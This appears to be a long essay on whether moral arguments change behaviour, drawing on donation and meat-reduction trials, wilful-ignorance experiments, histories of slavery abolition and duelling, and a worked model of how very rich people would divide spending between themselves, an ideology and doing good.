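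None of this shows that people respond to reasoning alone. *Engaging Charitable Giving* found that the texts seemed to work by engaging readers' emotions, imagination and interest, and the successful arguments may too. In Kauppinen's terms, a good argument may make it *seem* wrong to let a distant child go blind, and so produce an intuition that motivates by itself. The features that predict success also suit some moral conclusions better than others. It is easy to mention children and low costs when asking people to fund mosquito nets, but not when asking them to reorganise their lives around a strange moral theory.

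The gifts also cost participants little. Because they had only a 10% chance of receiving the bonus, each extra dollar they gave away cost them ten cents on average. Someone who gave nothing may already have been giving plenty elsewhere. These experiments show that some texts containing arguments can influence a small decision made minutes later, which is more than the earliest experiments suggested.

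### Trials of meat reduction

In diet trials, people are usually asked to do more, and the results are less encouraging. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, a summary of work by the Humane and Sustainable Food Lab, pools 41 studies of 112 attempts to make people eat less meat and other animal products. It includes only studies that assigned people at random, measured what they consumed at least a day after the treatment began, and had at least 25 people per group (or at least 10 groups, if whole classes were assigned at once). The attempts reduced consumption by an average of 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12). If consumption follows a bell curve, the average treated person ate less of these products than about 53% of untreated people did.

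Most of the attempts used persuasion, with arguments about animals, health or the environment, but some rearranged menus or told people that vegetarian food was popular. The figure of 0.07 therefore reflects more than moral argument. In the original papers, 95 of the 112 results were not statistically significant. Some of those studies were probably too small to detect a slight effect.

Adding 22 less strict studies, which had narrowly failed to qualify, raised the average effect to 0.20. *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* shows why results from small trials need caution. In an experiment with 39 people, those who watched a video on the environmental damage from animal farming were 2.5 times as likely as the control group to spend a voucher on a meatless meal. A further experiment with 102 people found a weaker effect.

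An earlier review of appeals to animal welfare, led by Maya Mathur, found more encouraging short-term effects. But it included intentions to eat less meat as well as actual eating, and intentions seem to change much more easily than behaviour, as Mathur and colleagues found in their documentary trials.

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the newer analysis. Reinstein, Capitán and Jan (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, describe both as critical overall. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1* (2025) calls the statistical analysis strong but objects that the researchers relied on earlier reviews and Google Scholar instead of a standard systematic search. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2*, praises the open data and code but criticises the handling of missing data, the exclusion of small studies, guesswork in calculating effect sizes and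 the lack of a serious assessment of bias. These criticisms are good reasons to doubt that the estimate of 0.07 is precise to two decimal places, but they are not evidence that the true effect is large. Including more small studies could easily make the estimate less accurate.

The class experiments at Riverside fit these results better than their titles suggest. By a standard conversion, purchases of all meat fell by about 0.09 standard deviations in the original study and 0.19 in the replication. The first figure is inside the confidence interval of the pooled estimate, and the second is somewhat above it. Both changes are modest but could still be worthwhile if they are cheap to produce and last.

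### Whether the changes last

Most of these experiments don't show whether people keep behaving differently. The charity studies measured a single choice. In the original Riverside study, the students' meat purchases showed no sign of returning to their old level for at least several weeks. In the replication, the pandemic closed the campus restaurants before the researchers could collect long-term data. One commenter on Schwitzgebel's blog taught Singer's essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" and saw several students start giving to charity, but those he followed up with stopped giving after the semester ended.

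The best evidence of a lasting change comes from Occidental College in Los Angeles, where Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Bustamante replaced an economics class with a talk on the effects of meat on the climate and health. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, the share of students' meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to about its old level by the end of the first year. But the Vegan Society's *Eating to Save the Planet* reports that the effect weakened after the first semester and remained statistically significant throughout that year. The longer-term data fit the Vegan Society's account better. Over three years and more than 100,000 meals, the share of meals with meat was 5.6 percentage points lower among students who had heard the talk, with no sign of a reversal.

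So a single class can change some people's habits for years. It is less clear that moral concern caused the change, because the talk also told students that eating less meat would be good for their own health.

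## Avoiding or refusing moral knowledge

The students at Riverside and Occidental College heard arguments about eating meat because the subject was on the syllabus. Outside a classroom, people can usually choose whether to listen. If moral beliefs motivate people, as internalists think, someone who likes her present life may have a reason not to listen. Whether she has one depends on the role morality plays in what she wants.

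### Morality as a preference or a constraint

In *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases* (1995), the economist Matthew Rabin compares two people who refuse to buy grapes because the growers might exploit farm workers. Paula cares about the workers, and dislikes harming them much as she dislikes sour grapes. Ruth cares only about her own pleasure, but she has an internal rule against doing anything too likely to hurt others. Rabin says Paula has moral preferences and Ruth has moral constraints. He argues that people pursue their preferences but try to get around their constraints.

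In his model, eating the grapes gives a pleasure of *v*, between 0 and 1, and does harm of size 1 with probability *q*. Eating them is worth *v* − *q* to Paula, so she eats them if *q* is no greater than *v*. Ruth enjoys the full *v* if *q* is below her limit, and she won't eat them if *q* is above it. If her limit equals *v*, the two women act the same way whenever they share a belief about the grapes.

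Paula and Ruth behave differently once they can find out whether there was exploitation. Suppose *v* is 0.5 and both think there is a 30% chance of exploitation, so both would eat the grapes. Someone then offers them a free and perfectly reliable report. Paula reads it, because it lets her eat the grapes only when they are harmless, which raises her expected benefit from 0.2 to 0.35. Ruth doesn't read it, because she already has permission to eat the grapes, and a 30% chance of losing that permission would cut her expected benefit from 0.5 to 0.35.

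Ruth does want information when her rule keeps her from eating the grapes, but only enough to satisfy the rule. If she thinks exploitation is 80% likely, her ideal source would either confirm it or lower her estimate to exactly 50%. With that source, she could eat the grapes 40% of the time, and the growers would be exploiting their workers in half of those cases. With the full report, she could eat them only 20% of the time. Rabin proves that, whatever information costs, someone like Ruth is at least as likely to cause harm as someone like Paula.

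Forcing free information on people can therefore change what they do. Paula would have read the report anyway, but Ruth will stop eating the grapes if she reads on the packet's label something she had avoided learning. Rabin also suggests getting people to settle their principles before they know what they would have to give up to follow them. The two women would no longer differ if Ruth's rule also covered how she informs herself, just as negligence law holds a company responsible for what it could easily have found out. Rabin's argument therefore depends on people being fairly lax about monitoring their own inquiries.

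### The wiggle-room experiment

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, gave people a free chance to learn whether their choice would hurt someone else. One participant, the chooser, picked option A or B, which set the payments for herself and an anonymous recipient. There were two possible sets of payments:

| Option | If their interests conflict | If their interests agree |
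|---|---|---|
| A | Chooser $6, recipient $1 | Chooser $6, recipient $5 |
| B | Chooser $5, recipient $5 | Chooser $5, recipient $1 |

In the baseline version, choosers saw every payment and knew that their interests conflicted with the recipient's. Of these choosers, 74% chose B, giving up $1 so that the recipient would get $4 more.

In the other version, choosers saw only that A would pay them $6 and B $5. They knew that the two sets of payments were equally likely, and they could click a button for free to find out which one applied. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 44% did not click, and 86% of this group chose A. Only 25% of the people who clicked and discovered a conflict chose A. Among all choosers whose interests conflicted with the recipient's, 37% chose B, half the baseline figure.

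Someone who wanted a fair division of the money would have clicked. Dana and his colleagues concluded that many people in the baseline had shared mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann mentions a more charitable explanation that he and Weiss proposed, which is that some people may sincerely think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. Their moral standard is real but lenient, much like Ruth's, and leaves them free not to look.

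Choosers might leave the recipient's payments hidden because clicking a button takes a little effort, or because doing nothing may feel less blameworthy than doing something. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, therefore had choosers open one of two folders, one marked as revealing the payments and the other as not revealing them. The experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Still, 53% chose not to know, and the share of fair choices in the conflict game fell from 78% to 22%. Only 27 students acted as choosers, so the percentages are rough, but the effect didn't depend on the button.

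### Excuses and inattention

Researchers have since repeated the experiment many times. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Vu, Soraperra and colleagues combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in versions of it. Of these participants, 40% avoided the information. Having the option to avoid it reduced generous choices by 15.6 percentage points, from 55% to 39% according to Linh Vu's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

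People may avoid the information because they want an excuse, or because they aren't paying attention. To separate these explanations, Vu and her colleagues compared people who chose to look with people whom the experimenters told. If inattention were the only cause of ignorance, those who chose to look would be no more generous than the others, but they were 7 percentage points more likely to share.

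If looking doesn't itself make people more generous, these figures suggest that about 37% of participants looked and would share in a conflict, while about 18% would have shared if told but didn't look. So about a third of the people willing to share stayed ignorant, compared with about half of those unwilling to. Inattention alone would have produced the same rate in both groups.

But this doesn't establish that anyone wanted an excuse. People who will take the $6 regardless have no use for the information, and if they don't look, those who do will be more generous than average. If some people who were willing to share also didn't look, because they weren't paying attention, that would explain why generosity fell.

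Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested more directly whether people avoid information to excuse selfishness. Across six studies, 62% to 73% of participants avoided the information when their own payment was at stake. When both payments went to other people, so participants had no selfishness to excuse, 41% to 56% still avoided it. Exley and Kessler conclude that concern about appearing selfish explains only 14% to 34% of the avoidance. In one version, participants received both payments themselves, and 55% still avoided the information even though it could have helped them earn more.

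When participants had to say whether they wanted the information before they could choose A or B, avoidance in the usual game fell from 65% to 21%. Ignorance may be a poorer excuse when people have to choose it explicitly. However, the same change also reduced avoidance from 45% to 20% in a version where only other people's money was at stake and their interests never conflicted, so laziness or confusion must have caused some of the original avoidance.

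*Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026) reports an experiment in which 878 people each made several decisions over ten days, some between themselves and a charity and some between two charities. Of the cases in which people stayed ignorant with their own money at stake, 41% came from people who stayed ignorant only in that situation. Another 33% came from people who never looked, even when one option was plainly better, which suggests inattention. A further 19% came from people who looked only when there was no trade-off.

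Only about half of the people in the 41% group shared when they could see all the payments. Most of the others chose selfishly whether or not they could see them, so ignorance gave them nothing except perhaps a clearer conscience. On the strictest count, then, about 21% of the ignorance fits the pattern of people who would share if they knew and who avoid knowing so that they can keep the money. The researchers inferred these motives from patterns of choice, but the figure falls within Exley and Kessler's range, which came from a different method.

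Excuse-seeking is therefore real but probably accounts for a minority of the ignorance in these games. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) found that the share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies, and even minor changes in wording can affect it. So we can't use any single laboratory rate to estimate how many people would avoid a moral truth that threatened their way of life. The recipient gets $1 whether the chooser wanted an excuse or was careless, but carelessness is easier to correct. In Exley and Kessler's studies, 97% of people chose the option that was better for everyone when they could see that it was.

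### From facts to values

Rabin's model is mainly about factual doubt, but he notes that *q* can also stand for doubt about what morality requires, such as whether someone who finds $100 in the street must hand it in. Someone who wants the facts may not want to resolve moral doubt. Paula's concern for farm workers gives her a reason to learn how growers treat them, but no reason to learn that something else matters more. She will welcome that news only if she also wants to do good de dicto, meaning she wants to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be.

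People seem to bend moral standards in their own favour. Spiekermann describes an experiment by James Konow in which pairs of people each stuffed ten envelopes. Konow credited one member of each pair with more money per envelope and told everyone that the difference was arbitrary. The better-paid member then divided the pair's total, and on average kept 59%. Next, the same people divided money between two strangers in the same position. They had nothing to gain, yet they gave more to the better-paid stranger. People who divided money only between strangers split it equally.

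Some participants had apparently convinced themselves that people with higher credits deserved a higher share, and then applied the principle consistently. Spiekermann concedes that they may instead have identified with the stranger who resembled them. He also describes an experiment by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez in which a proposer could offer a recipient an even split of $10, an $8–$2 split in the proposer's favour, or a coin toss between the two. The coin toss was considered fair by 81% of proposers but only 51% of recipients. Proposers also guessed that 76% of recipients would call it fair.

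Participants in these experiments distorted simple rules they already had for sharing small sums, rather than refusing to learn new ones. The experiments still make it doubtful that people avoid only inconvenient facts. People can often answer a moral question in their own favour more easily than a factual one, because they can't simply look up the moral answer.

### Three responses to open-ended reflection

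The moral knowledge that would matter most for the long-run future might come only from reflection with no fixed limits on where it could lead. Forethought describes three ways people could respond if offered such reflection, even with superintelligent advisers to help them.

People might accept moral reflection only if it preserves certain starting beliefs. An environmentalist might want help working out what environmentalism implies, but not whether it is correct. Politicians already treat their advisers this way. They choose people who broadly share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out, not whether its values are fundamentally mistaken.

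People could also accept that reflection would change their values and still decline to act on the result. Suppose a man is about to buy his wife a birthday present. He suspects that after countless years of ethical thought he could no longer justify giving her interests special weight, and would spend the money on someone else. He may well believe this and buy the present anyway.

People might also have no interest in moral reflection at all. Someone who wants only what is best for himself could use a brilliant adviser to get more of what he wants. Even if every adviser agreed about what is morally good, their agreement would not affect him, because he would not ask them about it.

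Forethought suspects that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on the good confusing or senseless, expect their views to survive it, or regard their more reflective selves as undesirably alien. The wiggle-room experiments can't confirm this guess about attitudes. Ruth avoids the report because she wants the grapes, but the environmentalist may give up a great deal for her cause, and her refusal to question it need not be an excuse for anything.

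Better reasoning won't necessarily overcome these refusals. In *Cure or curse?*, Hutmacher, Altenmüller and Winter review psychologists' disagreement over whether thinking harder makes people more or less biased against unwelcome information. They argue that the effect depends on the person's goal. If the same is true when people think with an adviser's help, an AI system could help someone who wants the truth correct her mistakes, but could also help someone else defend his beliefs against every objection.

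How advisers offer moral advice could also matter. If an adviser discusses ethics only when asked, inattentive people may never ask. If it raises a moral problem while helping with an ordinary decision, they have to decide whether to pursue it. Exley and Kessler's participants looked at the information much more often when they faced that choice directly, but they needed only one easily understood fact. Explaining a complex moral argument is harder. Forethought compares it to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. People who would accept such an argument after a million years of thought may not accept it when they first hear it.

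### Willingness to learn, and reasonable distrust

Many people do look. In the experiment by tho Pesch and her colleagues, 67% of participants revealed the payments in every situation, and 61% chose generously whether or not they could stay ignorant. Because looking was free and sharing cost them little money, this is weak evidence of how they would treat a demanding moral theory. But some people read Peter Singer knowing that he will ask them to give away much of their income, which is hard to explain if everyone treats morality as Ruth does.

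A few people even avoid information to behave well. Grossman and Hua cite experiments in which some participants chose not to see the payments so that they would not be tempted away from a generous choice. They describe this as rare and easily disrupted. It resembles keeping a resolution by refusing to reconsider it. Rabin's model supports a related argument for some moral dogmatism, that someone who would investigate only to find excuses may behave better by following a fixed rule.

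Refusing to defer to one's more reflective self can also be reasonable. If the husband learns that this self would no longer care especially about his wife, he could conclude that he has been overrating her interests, or that the long process of reflection had damaged his ability to see why love matters. If there is a moral truth, he needs some evidence that the process leads towards it. If there is no moral truth, it isn't clear why a distant self's preferences should replace his own. He also can't check an argument he isn't able to follow, so an adviser clever enough to lead him to truths beyond his understanding could equally well lead him to falsehoods.

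One way to tell reasonable distrust from excuse-making is to check whether it applies in both directions. Someone who distrusts long moral arguments should be as wary of one that would let her keep her money as of one that would require her to give it away. Ruth would fail this test because she investigates when she might learn that she may eat the grapes, and stops when she might learn that she may not. The husband could pass if he would be equally unmoved by a million-year argument that he owed his wife nothing and could spend the money on himself.

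## Whether moral argument brought about past reforms

In the 1770s, British and American politicians accused each other of responsibility for slavery. American patriots blamed British slave merchants, the British blamed American planters, and for some years very little changed. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown sees this as a sign of guilty consciences, since people don't trade blame over something they consider innocent. He also found many people who learned about the slave trade, were horrified and judged it wrong, but did nothing. About sixty years later, Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire. Historians have argued since at least the 1940s about what caused this change.

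### Old objections and a new movement

Objections to slavery were already old. A long tradition of European legal thought held that slavery violated natural law, although human law permitted it. In the mid-1500s, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish Crown's right to enslave the Native Americans it had conquered. But as Brown told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, critics before the eighteenth century attacked particular practices in particular places. The idea that slavery was illegitimate everywhere and should therefore be abolished came much later.

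Defenders of slavery had claimed that slaves were captives from just wars, whose captors had spared their lives. This defence, one of the main ones, also collapsed in the mid-eighteenth century, as critics came to treat it as a convenient fiction. So the arguments against slavery improved shortly before the abolition movement began, even though the basic objection was ancient.

Campaigners founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the African Slave Trade in 1787, and Parliament abolished the British trade in 1807. Most abolitionists expected slavery itself to decline after that, but it didn't. About ten years later, they began campaigning for people who were already enslaved. They first sought a register to detect smuggling, then milder treatment, then gradual emancipation, and finally immediate emancipation. Parliament passed the act that ended slavery in most of the empire in 1833.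 It paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation and required most of the people they had enslaved to keep working for them for several years.

### Whether slavery had stopped paying

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the Trinidadian historian Eric Williams argued that slavery helped finance Britain's industrial revolution and that mature industrial capitalism then destroyed the slave system (his summary is quoted in The Lakefront Historian's *Review of Capitalism and Slavery by Eric Williams*, 2014). If he was right, the abolitionists won when slavery was no longer economically worth defending, and their victory is poor evidence that moral beliefs can overcome economic interests.

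Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, argued that British slavery was at the height of its potential in 1807, and that public pressure forced the government to harm the country's economy. Brown agrees that the movement arose while the slave trade was flourishing. After a decade of debate, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books judged that Drescher had undercut a vital part of Williams's thesis, but thought later work by David Eltis could be read as reviving some of Williams's central points. The dispute has never entirely ended. Drescher (2011), in *Antislavery Debates*, names the historians Carrington and Ryden as still dissenting in the 2000s.

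If Drescher is right, a country gave up wealth for a moral cause, which is far more impressive than giving away an extra dollar in an experiment. But a reform can cost a country a lot while costing most of its supporters little. Planters and merchants bore much of the cost of ending the slave trade, and most of the people who signed petitions against it owned no slaves. Some did make at least a small sacrifice by boycotting sugar.

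### Why the movement began when it did

Brown (2006), in *Moral Capital*, rejects both economic necessity and a general growth of humanitarian feeling as explanations for British abolitionism. He connects the shift from antislavery sentiment to action with the American Revolution. Until then, nearly everyone with power in the empire benefited from keeping quiet about slavery. Once the political elite had split over America, each side found it useful to raise the subject. After the war, Britons were also anxious about what kind of empire and nation they had.

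The abolitionists had personal reasons too. Quakers, who supplied much of the movement's organisation, had owned slaves since they first arrived in the Americas. Some came to think a good Quaker could not own slaves, and giving up slaveholding became a test of purity that set the group apart from its neighbours. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the movement's most important figure in England, was 23 or 24 when it began and hoped to make his name. Brown thinks every abolitionist except the American Quaker Anthony Benezet had some other purpose that mattered to them at least as much as slavery did, though he doesn't think this made them insincere.

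Brown concludes that it is unusual for people to mobilise around their moral beliefs, and that ending slavery also had to seem useful to important people. This suggests that a society will not necessarily act on a moral truth as soon as most people accept it. But the abolitionists didn't need to care about the good above all else, because ambition and religious identity also gave them reasons to oppose slavery. Those motives happened to support abolition, and may not support the next moral cause.

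### Resistance by the enslaved

Brown's abolitionists took hardly any interest in what enslaved people wanted. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that enslaved people nonetheless helped to change others' moral beliefs. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she says that American slaveholders wrote many volumes claiming that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Many of them seem to have believed it. But slaves continually escaped north, while free workers did not go south in large numbers asking to be enslaved.

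Anderson holds that moral rules are ones that everyone could agree to live by. Whether people can accept a rule is partly an empirical question, and every escape or broken tool was evidence that enslaved people did not accept the rules they lived under. The powerful tend to miss such evidence because they assume arrangements that suit them suit everyone. They can also ignore criticism as long as it has no consequences for them. Anderson therefore thinks that correcting their bias takes "contention", by which she means protests, strikes, escapes and other actions that stop the usual rules from working.

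The later stages of British abolition fit Anderson's account well. Enslaved people revolted in Demerara in 1823 and in Jamaica in 1831. According to Drescher, the leaders tried to limit violence and negotiate, and they succeeded in strengthening abolitionism in Britain. Resistance doesn't explain as well why a movement formed in the 1780s, since enslaved people had always resisted. Her evidence also doesn't separate protest from argument, because the fact that people fled north is a very good premise for arguing that slavery made them miserable.

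### Honour

In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought a duel, even though the Church had long considered duelling immoral, Enlightenment philosophers had called it irrational, and it was illegal across Europe. Less than three decades later, according to The Independent's *The Honour Code*, it would have been inconceivable for a prime minister to fight one.

Kwame Anthony Appiah's *The Honor Code* (2010) covers duelling, the binding of girls' feet in China and the Atlantic slave trade. According to Times Higher Education's *Unshackling a great notion*, Appiah starts from the claim that people widely agreed all three were wrong long before effective movements arose to end them. He attributes the reforms to changes in ideas of honour. He told Big Think that honour is an entitlement to respect under some code, and that having a sense of honour means caring whether one is entitled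 to it.

A gentleman challenged to a duel might already have agreed that duelling was wrong. But his peers would despise him if he refused to fight, so another proof that duelling was wrong would not have helped him much. Once gentlemen stopped respecting duellists, he could act on his belief. This would explain how a practice can survive centuries of criticism and then disappear within a generation.

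Explaining a reform by a change in the code of honour leaves open why the code changed. People may revise their ideas of what deserves respect partly because of moral arguments. The philosopher Agnes Tam thinks British abolitionists succeeded because they gave Britons good reasons to redefine British honour. Codes of honour can also favour bad conduct, as the code of duelling did. A reviewer of Appiah's book in The New York Review of Books notes that Appiah himself emphasises that honour isn't always connected to moral values.

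### Whether argument was still necessary

In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, Kumar and May reply that Appiah and others have too narrow an idea of argument. They compare moral arguments to avocado trees, which can take many years to bear fruit. Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, an American congregation known for picketing funerals with hateful signs about gay people. She left in 2012, after years of debate with people she had befriended on Twitter. Their kindness made her willing to listen, but she says she might never have changed her mind without the arguments.

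On this view, it isn't surprising that the arguments against slavery were familiar long before it ended. Nigel Pleasants claims that abolition also depended on a practical alternative, wage labour. Kumar and May reply that alternatives are part of the moral reasoning, because if someone defends a practice by saying that society can't do without it, the example of a society that does without it shows that the defence is false.

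Kumar and May also give a more recent example. Many people discovered that a friend or relative they admired was gay, and reasoned that if there was nothing wrong with this person, there was probably nothing wrong with gay strangers. Kumar and May call this consistency reasoning, because it involves treating like cases alike. Measured anti-gay bias fell by 33% in about a decade.

The example is plausible, but it is hard to show that reasoning caused the change. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) criticizes a closely related theory by Kumar and Richmond Campbell, which relies on experiments about runaway trolleys. In one experiment, first judging a case of pushing a man to his death changed people's ratings of a second case, in which someone diverts the trolley with a switch, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. That is a small shift compared with coming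 to think that slavery is unjust. Repeated reasoning could add up to a larger change, but Rehren and Blunden know of no study that has followed people long enough to find out.

It is also hard to tell from historical evidence what caused a change in attitudes. Suppose a society learns more about an oppressed group and becomes less prejudiced. The people who learned more may not be the ones who became less prejudiced. Or people may have become less prejudiced first and more curious afterwards, or rising prosperity may have caused both changes. Rehren and Blunden conclude that "we have no idea" whether moral reasoning causes moral progress.

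Their conclusion applies only to reasoning as a direct cause, where many people reason their way to better beliefs. Reasoning could also work indirectly, by persuading a few people whose views then spread through law, prestige or conformity. Abolition looks more like the indirect case. Clarkson took up the cause after writing a prize essay at Cambridge on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. He was also ambitious, but he might have directed his ambition elsewhere if he hadn't written the essay.

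The rival explanations also depend on people having held moral beliefs. Blaming the Americans for slavery was useful to British politicians only because their audience thought slavery was shameful, and Britain could not have gained honour by abolishing something that everybody considered harmless. So the belief that slavery was wrong was probably necessary for abolition, but people held it for a very long time without abolishing slavery.

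### Factory farming

Brown thinks the best analogy for past attitudes to slavery is present attitudes to eating meat. People know that the animals suffer and that they could eat something else, but eating meat is just what people do. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, 49% of American adults supported a ban on factory farming. Yet factory farming, which Forethought notes did not exist in 1900, was killing over 70 billion land animals a year by 2025. Most of these are chickens, about 200 million a day.

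People can support a ban in a survey without giving anything up, and some of the 49% may not have thought about how it would affect the price of meat. But people do sometimes vote for restrictions on products they buy. In 2018, 63% of Californian voters approved a law against selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very cramped conditions. Concern may affect the law before it has much effect on shopping. British abolition also came through Parliament and did not depend on all consumers giving up sugar.

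The explanations of abolition suggest different ways to help farmed animals. If Brown is right, campaigners should look for powerful people who would benefit from reform. On Appiah's account, little will change until people are ashamed to serve guests factory-farmed chicken. On Pleasants's account, cheap substitutes matter most, and Kumar and May agree that good plant-based food removes some common objections to the moral case. Repeating the moral argument has so far had only a modest effect, as the classes on meat ethics showed.

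Ending factory farming may be harder than ending the slave trade. Most British voters and petitioners could oppose the slave trade without changing how they lived, whereas most people who oppose factory farming buy its products several times a week.

### From past progress to a good future

Past reforms might still be a reason to expect a good future if some dependable process produced them. Huemer (2016) argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that this process is the gradual discovery of moral truth. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Governments across most of the world abolished judicial torture, and every country made slavery illegal. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half of all countries are now.

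Huemer thinks that explaining each change separately would leave a remarkable coincidence, because all the changes fit a liberal outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects their dignity and opposes needless violence. Slavery may have become less profitable as countries industrialised, but that wouldn't explain why women gained the vote or why war came to seem less glorious. Genetic evolution is too slow to have caused these changes. He argues that the simplest explanation is that liberalism is correct and people are slowly finding this out, much as they found out how old the Earth is.

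Hopster (2019) argues in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that antirealism explains the same history better. Forethought suggests several explanations that don't require moral truth. Liberal societies may have done better economically once they industrialised, or countries may have conformed in order to trade and avoid war. Or liberal values may have spread in one big wave that could easily have turned out differently, for example if Germany had won the Second World War. The economic explanation would account for much of the coherence that impresses Huemer, but it gives no reason to expect the trend to continue if machines do all the work and human labour loses its economic value.

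Contingency also reduces the amount of evidence. Huemer plots when 49 countries abolished slavery and asks whether so many abolitions could be a coincidence. Brown answers that Britain was the most powerful country in the world and used diplomatic and military pressure to make others follow. He overstates this when he says that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or force, since the revolution that began in Haiti in 1791 overthrew slavery there while Britain was still trading in slaves. But because of British influence, the 49 abolitions were far from independent of one another.

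Suppose a country would abolish slavery with probability 90% if moral progress is reliable, and 30% if it is mostly luck. Someone who starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should become almost certain that progress is reliable after 49 independent abolitions. If all 49 depended on a single event in Britain, she should be only 75% confident. Brown thinks abolition was very unlikely given the state of the eighteenth-century world, and that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, though he admits that nobody can prove this.

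Calling these changes progress also means judging history by values that the same history produced. Huemer finds it hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have become less liberal, but the record is more mixed by other moral standards. For utilitarians who think it is good to create more happy lives, the move to smaller families may have been an enormous loss. Forethought estimates that the United States would have over a billion people today if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. Mass imprisonment and factory farming look like moral decline on many views, including most liberal ones.

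Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes to avoid the circle by judging how a change came about. If people changed their norms because they had corrected a bias or tried out a new way of living, that is a reason to think the new norms are better. This helps but doesn't entirely remove the problem. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* points out, in its account of her work, that social movements can be reactionary too, so protest alone can't be the test. To say that abolitionists corrected a bias and their opponents did not, one must already assume that everybody's acceptance counts equally, which many past societies would have rejected.

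Another option is to judge abolition by the standards of people at the time. If many slaveholders and merchants already suspected that slavery was wrong, then ending it was an improvement by their own standards. But then abolition is mainly evidence that societies can eventually act on what they believe, and much weaker evidence that they can discover moral truths that nobody yet suspects.

Even a reliable process might not solve the remaining moral problems. If Anderson is right, moral beliefs improved largely because oppressed people made themselves impossible to ignore, but chickens can't organise to do the same. Forethought adds that people may one day design digital minds that enjoy their servitude and never complain, and that people who never come to exist can't object to their nonexistence.

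Advocates sometimes succeed on behalf of those who cannot speak for themselves, as with laws that protect young children and some animals. But without correction from the victims, even sympathetic advocates can go badly wrong. Anderson told the Prindle Institute for Ethics about the eighteenth-century philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who argued that denying women equal rights violated their rights and should end at once. He accepted that slavery also violated the rights of slaves, but he wanted to protect the economy and the slaveholders' fortunes, so he proposed a gradual emancipation that would have kept most of those born into slavery in his day enslaved for decades.

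## What very rich people and societies would spend their wealth on

Condorcet was willing to leave people enslaved for decades because he feared the cost of freeing them at once. Much richer people might not have to choose between their moral beliefs and their comfort. Forethought expects advanced AI to make the people who decide how society goes millions or even billions of times richer than we are today, and considers an argument that this is a reason for optimism. Most people want things for themselves but also want, at least a little, to do good. Self-interested wants usually have steeply diminishing returns. A second house improves someone's life less than the first did, and a tenth hardly improves it at all. The wish to help others may diminish much more slowly, since curing the thousandth child of malaria does as much good as curing the first. On this argument, a rich enough person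 would spend nearly everything on doing good, even if she cared about it only weakly.

Carl Shulman makes a similar argument in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He thinks that a tiny share of the available resources could give every living human a very high standard of living, and that people would have few selfish uses for the rest. His clearest example is a galaxy so distant that the expansion of the universe would prevent anyone who went there from returning. He expects weaker preferences to decide what happens to such places, including preferences for beauty, nature, having many descendants, and making the world better from an impartial point of view. Only the last of these is plainly a wish to do good.

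Paul Christiano also argued in 2013 that the future will be good, though he relied more on patient people's tendency to end up with a growing share of wealth. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a reply to him, doubts that people with good values would make the future go well even if they had disproportionate influence over it.

### A worked example

Suppose a woman gets ln(*c*) units of satisfaction from spending *c* million dollars on herself, and 0.1 units from each million she spends on the good. She divides all her wealth between the two. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so once she has spent *c* million on herself, another million adds only about 1/*c* units. She keeps spending on herself until 1/*c* falls to 0.1, at $10 million, and spends the rest on the good.

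With $10 million or less, she gives nothing. With $20 million she gives half, with $100 million she gives 90%, and with $1 billion she gives 99%. Her values don't change, and they aren't especially generous. If she had $1 million, another dollar for herself would be worth ten times as much to her as a dollar for the good. Someone who cared a hundred times less, at 0.001 per million, would give nothing until she had $1 billion, but would give away 99.9% of $1 trillion.

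Now suppose she also has an ideological preference, meaning that she wants the world to fit a particular moral, political or religious view whether or not that view is correct. Say she wants to spread a creed, and each million she spends on it is worth 0.11 to her. She now stops spending on herself at about $9 million and spends the other $991 million on the creed. She spends nothing on the good, although she cares about it exactly as much as before, because another million for the creed is always worth more to her than another million for the good, even though the difference is only 10%.

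The result is very different if spending on the creed has diminishing returns. She might badly want a temple in every city but care less about a second one. Suppose that after she has spent *h* million on the creed, another million is worth 11/(100 + *h*). The first million is still worth 0.11, but the value falls to 0.1 once she has spent $10 million, and she spends everything after that on the good. If her wish to do good also diminishes, so that another million is worth 10/(100 + *g*) after she has spent *g* million on it, she still spends the first $10 million on the creed but divides the rest between the two.

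| How she would spend $1 billion | Herself | The creed | The good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No creed, constant returns to the good | $10m | $0 | $990m |
| Constant returns to both | $9m | $991m | $0 |
| Diminishing returns to the creed only | $10m | $10m | $980m |
| Diminishing returns to both | $55m | $500m | $445m |

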